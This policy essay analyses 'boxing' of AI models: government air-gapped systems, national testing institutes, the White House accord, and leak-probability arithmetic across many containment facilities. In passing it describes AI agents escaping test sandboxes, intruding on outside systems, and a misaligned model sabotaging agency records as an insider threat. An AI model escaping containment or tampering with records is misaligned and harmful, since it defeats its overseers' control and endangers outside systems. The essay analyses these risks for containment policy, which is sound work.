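Six large companies voluntarily promised audits by signing a White House accord in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. But the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and companies could try to meet that aim through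 monitoring without building a stronger box.

### Why governments want systems of their own

An intelligence agency needs a model that runs inside its own secure network, because it cannot paste secret documents into a commercial chatbot on the internet. Microsoft set up such a system for US intelligence agencies in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4.

Governments also worry that a foreign supplier or government could cut off their access to AI. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The block ended on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that the testing would continue, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence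 of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A government that holds its own copy of a model's weights has less reason to fear that a supplier will withdraw or change the model. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company, according to *White House to meet with top AI companies* (Gold, 2026). In July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

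Military demand for AI is growing quickly. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 promises national security staff the most capable models "without delay" (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). An analyst quoted by AP put US defence spending on autonomous systems and AI at $13.5 billion.

Some of these systems will run in isolation because they must work where connections are poor or an enemy is jamming them. Jim Nottingham, an executive at the computer maker HP, gives a naval example in FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure*. A model on a ship can analyse reconnaissance images and send only each vessel's type and position, rather than the raw images. Such a model is isolated but not boxed, because officers may act on what it reports, and a military AI must be able to affect something outside its own computer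 to be useful.

### Facilities that test dangerous behaviour

Governments also want to check developers' safety claims for themselves. For that they need secure test facilities.

Britain has the best-known boxes. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on the companies' goodwill.

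Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

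The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It receives 10 million dollars a year. At the earlier illustrative price of 2 dollars an hour, the whole budget would rent about 570 accelerators for a year, enough for about 44 copies of a trillion-parameter model. That would leave no money for salaries or secure buildings. Other agencies may take over some of the work. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in May the administration was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government.

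Both institutes face a conflict between protecting the weights and containing the AI. If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and gives testers remote access, the test needs a live connection, so it cannot take place behind an air gap. To allow an air-gapped test, the developer would have to either hand over the weights, which would create another place they could be stolen from, or let government testers work inside its own building. Working there would give the company more control over what the testers saw.

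Open-weight models avoid this problem because testers can download them. Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* reports that the director of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that it has tested Chinese open-weight models on air-gapped systems. The agency has not revealed which models it tested or how. Webtekno thinks ENISA wanted to keep European data away from companies that Chinese law can compel to help the intelligence services. It also expects the agency to look for weaknesses hidden in the weights and to gather evidence for enforcing EU law. If that is right, ENISA used an air gap partly to keep data secret, though it would also contain a model that misbehaved during a test.

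Ten other countries have set up institutes similar to UK AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. An institute can publish guidance and check chatbots for harmful answers without having anywhere to test a dangerous agent safely. The table gives examples from four other countries and separates safety work from efforts to control their own AI.

| Country | Safety testing and research | National control of AI |
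| --- | --- | --- |
| China | A network of research institutions, launched in 2025, represents the country in international safety work | Local governments run DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own servers |
| France | An institute formed in 2025 coordinates the work of existing state bodies | The armed forces ministry has an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral |
| Japan | An institute set up in 2024 publishes guides to testing | The government subsidises computing for companies that train Japanese models |
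| India | An institute announced in 2025 works through universities and other research bodies | The IndiaAI Mission gives domestic developers cheap access to accelerators |

There is little public information on whether these four countries have isolated facilities for testing agents. The programmes in the last column concern who owns or controls the AI, and most do not require it to be disconnected. A Japanese or Indian model can run on ordinary servers and serve customers over the open internet.

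### The White House's unpublished framework

The US government has kept much of its work with AI companies secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Mondaq explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, and that classified benchmarks determine which models qualify.

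On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was complete. It would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At a meeting the next day, officials told a handful of companies that the White House would not publish the framework, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among those invited.

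*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described this as work on secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Five Democratic senators asked Trump to help Congress make testing permanent by law, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026). Semafor found that people in the industry worried that companies the White House had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

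The government has good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers would learn which skills it considered most dangerous. But a company or an allied government cannot build a box to a standard it is not allowed to read. The known tests also measure how well a model can hack, and nobody can work out from that how strong the model's box should be. So the framework has given companies little reason to stop designing their own boxes.

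### Keeping outsiders out and keeping an AI in

In June 2026, the software company Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia offered US government agencies AI that runs on air-gapped systems. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), an agency trains one of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on its own data, runs the resulting model on its own hardware and keeps the weights. Palantir's software controls who may use which data and keeps records for auditors.

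A true air gap blocks traffic in both directions, so it would also stop the model from attacking a company on the internet. But Mitchell's article describes isolation from "unsecured" networks, which doesn't rule out links to secure ones. The US military's network for secret information, for example, connects bases around the world, so an AI that broke out of its sandbox there could travel far without using the internet.

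The contents of the box matter even more. The designers of a test facility fill it with fake companies and money so that the AI has nothing valuable to damage, but an agency gives its AI real records to work on. That AI could do serious harm by altering an intelligence summary or deleting a warning, even if it sent nothing outside the box.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares such a system to a disloyal employee. It argues that the risk from a misaligned model inside an agency can be functionally indistinguishable from that of human staff, and that government programmes for detecting insiders have not adapted. Security staff can check an employee's background, finances and foreign contacts, but these checks don't work on a model. A model that can read every file on a project may also have wider access than most employees. The paper therefore recommends continuously evaluating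 and monitoring the models.

The two purposes also call for different treatment of the model over time. Babcock and colleagues wanted to reset a container's hardware to a pristine state after every test. Palantir's customers can keep refining their models with new data and feedback from live operations. This makes the models more useful, but it could also preserve unwanted behavior or a message left by an earlier version.

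Secrecy can also make failures harder to learn from. The discoveries of 2026 spread from company to company because OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed what their agents had done. If an agent misbehaved on a classified network, other agencies might never hear about it, and outside researchers almost certainly wouldn't.

An agency could get both kinds of protection by putting a well-designed sandbox inside its secure network and giving the AI only the files needed for each task. Some equipment already serves both purposes. Nottingham mentions computers with their Wi-Fi and Bluetooth antennas physically removed, which closes a route that spies or an AI could use. The rest of the work would cost extra, and buyers worried only about spies have little reason to pay for it.

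### What works against separate boxes

Copying the world in which an AI will work is expensive because, although stored web pages are cheap, the copy also needs online services that respond. If imitating one service took 10,000 dollars' worth of engineers' time, imitating a thousand would cost 10 million dollars, the US testing centre's entire yearly budget. OpenAI can afford an offline world, but a small company that sells a shopping agent probably cannot, and its agent has to use live shops anyway.

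Small companies can buy a test environment from a contractor such as Irregular, as large ones do. Specialists may build better environments than a developer would, and they can spread the cost over many customers. But four companies that use the same supplier do not have four fully separate boxes.

Almost any government could afford the hardware to run a powerful model in its own box. Running a trillion-parameter model takes 13 accelerators, which would cost 390,000 dollars at an illustrative 30,000 dollars each. But training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators, which few countries have, and developers of closed models rarely hand over their weights. For many governments, open-weight models may therefore be the only advanced AI they can put behind an air gap.

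### Open-weight models are outside every box

A box around a downloaded open-weight model protects bystanders during testing, but it does not contain the other copies, which remain on public websites and an unknown number of private computers. If testers find that a closed model is dangerous, its developer can delay the release or withdraw the model. With a dangerous open-weight model, testers can warn people to repair their systems, but nobody can recall the copies.

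Open models are also catching up in hacking. In AI Security Institute evaluations, recent ones were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If a company delayed a closed model by three months to test it in a box, and open developers kept to their own schedule, a lead of four to seven months would shrink to one to four months. In practice the lead might shrink less, because open developers can learn from closed models after their release, so the delay could slow them too.

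The main government tests may not cover open models. When the White House finished its framework, companies did not know whether it would include open weights, according to Gold. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reported that week that it did not. The Democratic senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and easier to use. Stricter boxes for closed models could have a similar effect if they delayed those models or raised their prices.

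Open weights also have safety advantages. Nvidia argues that they let independent researchers find weaknesses and unintended behaviour that the developer missed. ENISA needed downloadable weights to run its air-gapped tests, and a university would need them too. But each new open release adds a system that a company or government can study in a box but cannot confine to it, because others can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

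### Who will probably run a box

The leading AI companies will almost certainly keep running their own software boxes for training and testing. OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and careless connections have carried more serious consequences since the investigations that followed the 2026 incidents. It is somewhat more likely than not that at least one of the leading companies will also use a physically disconnected facility for its most dangerous hacking tests by the end of 2028. A company is unlikely to put all its research behind an air gap, because that would cut off its staff and the outside services they rely on. Smaller companies will mostly rent their test environments, and many that build on open-weight models will test them on ordinary computers connected to the internet.

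The United States already runs isolated AI for secret work, and China very probably does too. Both have strong military reasons to expand it. Both are also likely to have facilities designed to contain a dangerous AI, but it is much less certain that these will be good, since the American centre has little money and China has published little about its own. Britain will very probably keep its test ranges, although their value depends on access to models that other countries control.

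Most other states will probably have some AI under national control, often an open-weight model in a domestic data centre. Far fewer will build a box meant to hold a dangerous agent. Britain and the ten countries with similar institutes are about one in 18 of the world's states, and some of those institutes may never have a secure test range. For the other states, finding specialists who can design the tests and keep the facility disconnected is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the computers. Several small countries could share one facility, as EU members can already do to some extent through ENISA.

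## One box or many: the arithmetic of failure and the case for shared rules

Several small countries would save money by sharing one test facility and would have fewer boundaries to guard. Each separate facility gives an AI another chance to get out, and an AI that can spread over the open internet needs only one of them to fail. The danger of adding facilities depends mainly on how reliable they are and whether they tend to fail together.

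### The chance of at least one leak

Let p be the chance that a box leaks at least once in a year, and n the number of boxes. Assume for now that every box has the same p and that the boxes fail independently, so a leak from one makes a leak from another neither more nor less likely. One box holds for the year with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n hold is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one box leaks:

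P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each box independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with one box, 9.6% with 10, 39.5% with 50 and about 50% with 69. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance that a well-run box leaks.

The formula works for years as well as boxes. One box that runs for ten years has the same 9.6% chance of a leak as ten boxes that run for one year. To keep the combined risk of ten boxes down to 1% a year, each would need a p of about 0.1%. With 50 boxes, the same limit would allow each box only about one leak in 5,000 years.

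For the software boxes in use today, even 1% looks optimistic. In 2026, four leading developers and UK AISI each acknowledged at least one leak. If p were 50%, the chance of at least one leak among ten boxes would be 99.9%. The risk may also grow as models get better at finding flaws. If ten boxes each started at 1% and their risk doubled every year, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be 96%, compared with 39.5% if the risk stayed at 1%.

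A leak might not be a disaster, but the formula counts a model that scans a few outside computers the same as one that copies its weights to another continent. If one leak in a hundred led to a disaster, ten boxes, each with a p of 1%, would cause a disaster about once every thousand years.

### When boxes share a fault

Boxes do not fail independently if their operators use the same virtual machine or hire the same contractor. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that an AI finds a flaw in something all ten boxes share, and that each box also has a 0.5% chance of failing through a fault of its own. Any one box is then about as likely to leak as before, since 1 − 0.995 × 0.995 is 0.9975%. For no box to leak, the shared part and all ten separate parts have to hold. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

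1 − 0.995 × 0.995^10 = 1 − 0.995^11 ≈ 5.4%

This is well below 9.6%. But the chance that all ten boxes fail in the same year rises from one in a hundred billion billion to about one in 200.

| Arrangement | At least one leak in a year | Every box leaks in the same year | Average number of leaking boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Ten boxes with independent faults | 9.6% | practically nil | 0.1 |
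| Ten boxes with half the risk shared | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.1 |

The last column shows that sharing parts leaves the average number of leaks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer, worse years. If one escaped AI would already be beyond anyone's control, nine more would make little difference, so it would be better to share parts and have fewer bad years. But if defenders could deal with one escape and not with ten at once in ten countries, operators should use different designs. The known leaks of 2026 were small enough to deal with one at a time, which favours variety for now, though the case for it weakens as AI becomes more capable.

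The example also assumes that nobody reacts to the first failure. In practice, the other operators could repair the shared part before their own boxes leaked, but only if the first operator noticed the leak and told them. Quick reporting is therefore most useful to operators whose boxes have a lot in common.

### The least careful operator

Real boxes differ, so each needs its own p. The chance of at least one leak becomes

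1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose nine careful operators each run a box with a 0.1% chance of leaking, and a tenth, careless operator runs one with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one box leaks is 10.8%, nearly all of it from the tenth box. If the nine careful operators made their boxes perfect, the combined risk would fall only to 10%. If the careless operator cut its risk to 1%, still ten times that of each other box, the combined risk would fall to 1.9%.

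A careful operator who wants to prevent leaks may therefore do more good by helping a careless one than by improving its own box. Helping is probably cheaper too, since the careless operator's box is likely to have simple faults. But the careless operator may be a commercial rival or a hostile state, and may not want help. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) is a survey of proposals that includes several ideas of this kind, such as selling safety tools as a service and spreading knowledge of safety among the main developers.

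Even when all operators are equally careful, one of them can make the worst mistake. Suppose ten laboratories each judge whether a dangerous type of model is safe to connect to the internet, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one connects the model is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can affect a group whose members all mean well, because any one of them can act without the agreement of the rest.

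An operator with no box has a p of 1, which makes one of the factors in the formula zero and a leak certain, however good the other boxes are. This is already true of open-weight models, which anyone can run on a connected computer. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* adds that malicious users can alter these models to get around their safeguards.

The formula is therefore useful only for models more capable than the best ones that people can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models as advancing in a "tight loop", with open developers repeatedly catching up. If open models lag by four to seven months, as UK AISI's recent hacking tests suggest, a box gives the world about that much time to prepare for each new level of ability. After that, a leak adds to a danger that already exists.

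### What many boxes have in their favour

Besides limiting shared faults, separate boxes allow independent checks. Suppose a test for some dangerous behaviour has a 20% chance of missing it. If three institutes test the same model by independent methods, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But each institute needs its own box, and if each box has a 1% chance of leaking, the combined risk for three is about 3%. Whether the extra checks are worth the extra risk depends on how much harm the missed behaviour could do after release. If the institutes all used the same questions, they might all miss the same thing, and the extra boxes would add risk with little benefit.

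Separate boxes also prevent one owner from controlling all the most capable AI. In April 2026, Yoshua Bengio argued that Anthropic's Mythos showed how AI concentrates power, and that private companies should not oversee such important decisions alone (Fortune, 2026). He wanted a public agency to take charge of those decisions. If a single body held all the best models, its leaders could misuse them even if nothing leaked.

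Rival states may not tolerate a single owner of advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect competitors to sabotage a state that bids for sole control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. An attack on a data centre could break open an AI box, so a facility that other governments see as a threat is less secure than its engineering suggests.

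The main objection to many boxes is that their advantages depend on the boxes differing in design. Ten companies that buy their test environments from two suppliers have ten sets of staff who can make mistakes, but at most two designs. They have the drawbacks of many boundaries and little of the protection that variety should bring. Competition makes this worse, because if one company spends an extra month on its box, a rival may release its AI first.

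### One shared facility

A single international facility would have one boundary, and its members could pool the few specialists who know how to contain a capable AI. They could also afford a large offline world and a security team that watches every test, which a small institute could not. On the simple formula, one box with a p of 5% is safer than ten with a p of 1% each, because the ten have a combined risk of 9.6%.

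This comparison leaves out how much work each box does. Suppose each test has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a leak. Ten boxes that each run 1,000 tests a year would have a combined annual risk of about 9.5%, the same as one facility that runs all 10,000. Merging the boxes reduces the risk only if the faults come from how a site is set up or run, such as a forgotten connection or an untrained administrator, or if the shared facility avoids duplicate tests. One competent site could have avoided the open connections of 2026, but not necessarily the new flaws that OpenAI's agents found.

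Turchin and colleagues describe two models for a joint project. One is an "AI CERN", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would collaborate on an AI that prevents anyone from building a dangerous one. The other is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They suggest that a first effort staffed by the best scientists may be more careful than later ones. For example, Manhattan Project scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, whereas the Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives intended for their first bomb while assembling it.

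These examples are weak evidence. Two scientists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, died after accidents with the same piece of plutonium in 1945 and 1946, so not all of its staff were careful either. CERN is also an awkward model, because it publishes its results and they give no country a military advantage. The weights of a leading AI would give a country such an advantage, and the country hosting the facility could seize them.

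A shared facility would also be a tempting target for thieves, and if it had to close after an accident, testing would stop for all its members. There would be a single box only if nobody else kept or built one. If ten operators kept their boxes and built a shared one of the same quality, there would be eleven, with a combined risk of 10.5%. Closing the others would require an enforceable ban, which companies that want to develop their own models would resist.

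A more realistic plan would be a shared facility for only the most dangerous tests, such as hacking exercises with the safeguards off. Companies would keep their own boxes for ordinary work but run those tests only at the facility. It could also serve countries that cannot staff a secure site, and it would not have to hold every leading model permanently. A developer would still have to trust the facility with the weights, or send staff to bring them in and erase them afterwards.

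### Local and global solutions

With many boxes, each country's safety depends partly on boxes in other countries. Turchin and colleagues therefore divide safety measures into local solutions, which make one AI safe, and global ones, which deal with every AI that anyone might build. Boxing and alignment are both local. Even if one company had a flawless box, people would still be at risk from AIs built elsewhere.

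The survey sorts the global solutions by how many advanced AIs would end up existing. A worldwide ban would leave none. Alternatively, a single AI might stop others from appearing, or many might police each other. In a fourth group of solutions, people would become part of the AI systems or direct them from within. These options are drastic, and the survey concerns AI at or above human level.

A local solution can also become global through what the survey calls a transfer mechanism, such as an international agreement requiring everyone to adopt it. This matters most for boxes. According to the survey, some local solutions do not scale up, or do so only by unsafe or unethical means. An air gap seems fairly easy to scale, because the method is public and one operator's use doesn't make it less effective for others. But it scales only to operators willing to accept slower research.

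The survey discusses an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members would follow safety rules and accept inspections in exchange for access to each other's recent results. When countries defy nuclear inspectors, other states can use sanctions or force. Turchin and colleagues think an AI agency would need to act faster and have tighter control, and that it would amount to a world government for containing AI. In 2019 they saw little chance of such a body unless a spectacular accident happened first.

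AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. A uranium plant is large and takes years to build, while a company can change a software sandbox as soon as the inspector leaves. The survey's alternative is to control something scarce that AI needs. By its count, the world had about 200 chip factories, few enough to monitor, though closing them would not affect the chips people already own.

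An agency that only sets standards for boxes and collects reports of leaks would need much less power than the one in the survey. It could not stop a determined government from building what it liked, but it could help operators who want good boxes and lack the knowledge, and it would make carelessness easier to see.

### The scientists' letter

The open letter of 13 October 2026 that asked for air gaps also proposed such an agency. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, said the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security because models were breaking out of their tests (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The letter had more than 200 signatories on the first day, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off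 From Internet* gives a later count of 463 from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook. By 19 October there were 499.

The letter recommends that organisations developing, deploying or testing models with hacking skills immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models". It also calls on governments and experts to set up an international body to standardise methods that, "unlike air gapping, allow for greater access outside the sandbox". Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would track them, and the failures would eventually become public.

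The air gap is meant to last only until researchers agree on a safer way to connect the models. According to Infocom, the signatories want developers to limit what models that stay connected may do, and to take into account how poorly anyone can predict their behaviour. They ask for more research on alignment as well as stronger boxes.

The recommendations match the different parts of the risk quite well. An air gap should reduce p for each box that has one. Standards could help the least careful operators, who contribute most to the total. A register would help with shared faults by collecting reports of events that are rare for any one operator. If a fault causes a leak once in every 50 years of running a box, an operator with one box would wait 50 years on average to see it. A register covering 50 boxes would receive about one report a year.

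Common standards could introduce a fault shared by every box. Suppose a standard cut each box's own risk of leaking from 1% to 0.2%, but required a component with a 0.2% chance of a flaw that opened every box. The chance of at least one leak among ten boxes would fall from 9.6% to 2.2%, but the chance that all ten leaked together would rise from almost zero to 0.2%. The standards body could avoid much of this added risk by specifying what a box must block and how to test it, while letting operators choose their own equipment.

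The recommendations leave out some important details. They do not define "cyber-capable", and many leading models now have some hacking skill. NDTV describes the air gap as a precaution during testing, but the first recommendation also covers organisations that deploy models. If companies applied it to their finished products, customers could no longer use them over the internet. The word "eventually" is also too vague. A victim needs to hear about a leak within hours, other operators within days, and the public perhaps only after the repairs, so the body would need a different deadline for each.

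Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and blamed the incidents on engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The letter partly supports his view, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If LeCun is right, there is less reason to fear the models themselves, but standards and incident reports, which aviation has used for decades, are good at reducing engineering failures.

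Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, responded that the EU's AI Act was sufficient. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it applies to companies that offer their models in the EU and exempts military systems. It would not cover a foreign army's test facility or a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

A more practical objection to air gaps is that offline tests are less realistic. AI companies were already debating this in August, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Federico Charosky, who founded the Scottish security company Quorum Cyber, told the publication, "We can't put this genie back in the box." That is true of the open-weight models already in circulation, but it is a poor reason to connect a stronger model that so far exists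 only on its developer's computers.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a similar body. His "technology stability board" would regulate how developers test and release models, and would collect incident reports. This goes further than the letter, since the board could delay a product. The Trump administration opposes binding rules that might slow innovation, so the United States, which has the most leading developers, is unlikely to join soon.

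### The White House accord

The US government chose a voluntary agreement with companies. On 29 September 2026, two weeks before the letter, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company needs internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

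The four layers could fail together because the auditor and the board will depend largely on records from the company's own monitoring. If the monitoring fails to record an event, as it did in several of the 2026 incidents, the other three layers may never detect it. An auditor who attacks the box would provide a much more independent check than one who reads reports about it.

Reuters reports that the board committees should hold their first compliance reviews by 31 January 2027. The companies have therefore begun to carry out the accord, at least on paper. The accord has no public register and no body to compare the companies' results, so a company that finds a fault does not have to warn the others under its terms.

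The accord also covers only six companies, all American. They are among the richest developers and probably not the least careful. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Irregular, the contractor linked to incidents at four developers, although a company could make its suppliers meet the same standard. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Binding commitments would reach other American companies, but the US government would still have no authority over boxes abroad.

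### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Bengio told Fortune in April that any serious international response had to include China, whose best models he thought were about six months behind America's. The two governments took a first step during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese government to "AI".

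At first these promises had little substance. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argued that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and to be able to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays The Hindu, gives a similar account.

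A prompt warning could be valuable. If copies of an escaped AI doubled every five days, responders warned ten days earlier would face a quarter as many. A warning could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercises wanted to respond very differently to a Chinese attack and to a rogue AI. A call from Beijing saying that one of its tests had gone wrong might help them tell which they faced, though they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

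Governments can share only what they know over the channel. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had stopped it. If a company does not notice a leak, or does not tell its government, the government will not know to warn the others. National reporting rules would therefore make the channel more useful, but neither the accord nor the joint statements include any.

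Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. This might prevent an AI from starting a war on official orders, but it does not directly affect whether a test facility leaks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found that the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

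Rivalry gives both governments reasons to keep quiet about their boxes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent argued that America's technological lead was its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that admitted a leak might give its rival a reason for further restrictions, and a detailed account of how the box failed could reveal the model's abilities. The two governments could start by sharing information that reveals little, such as that a leak has happened, which outside networks the AI has reached and how to recognise its traffic.
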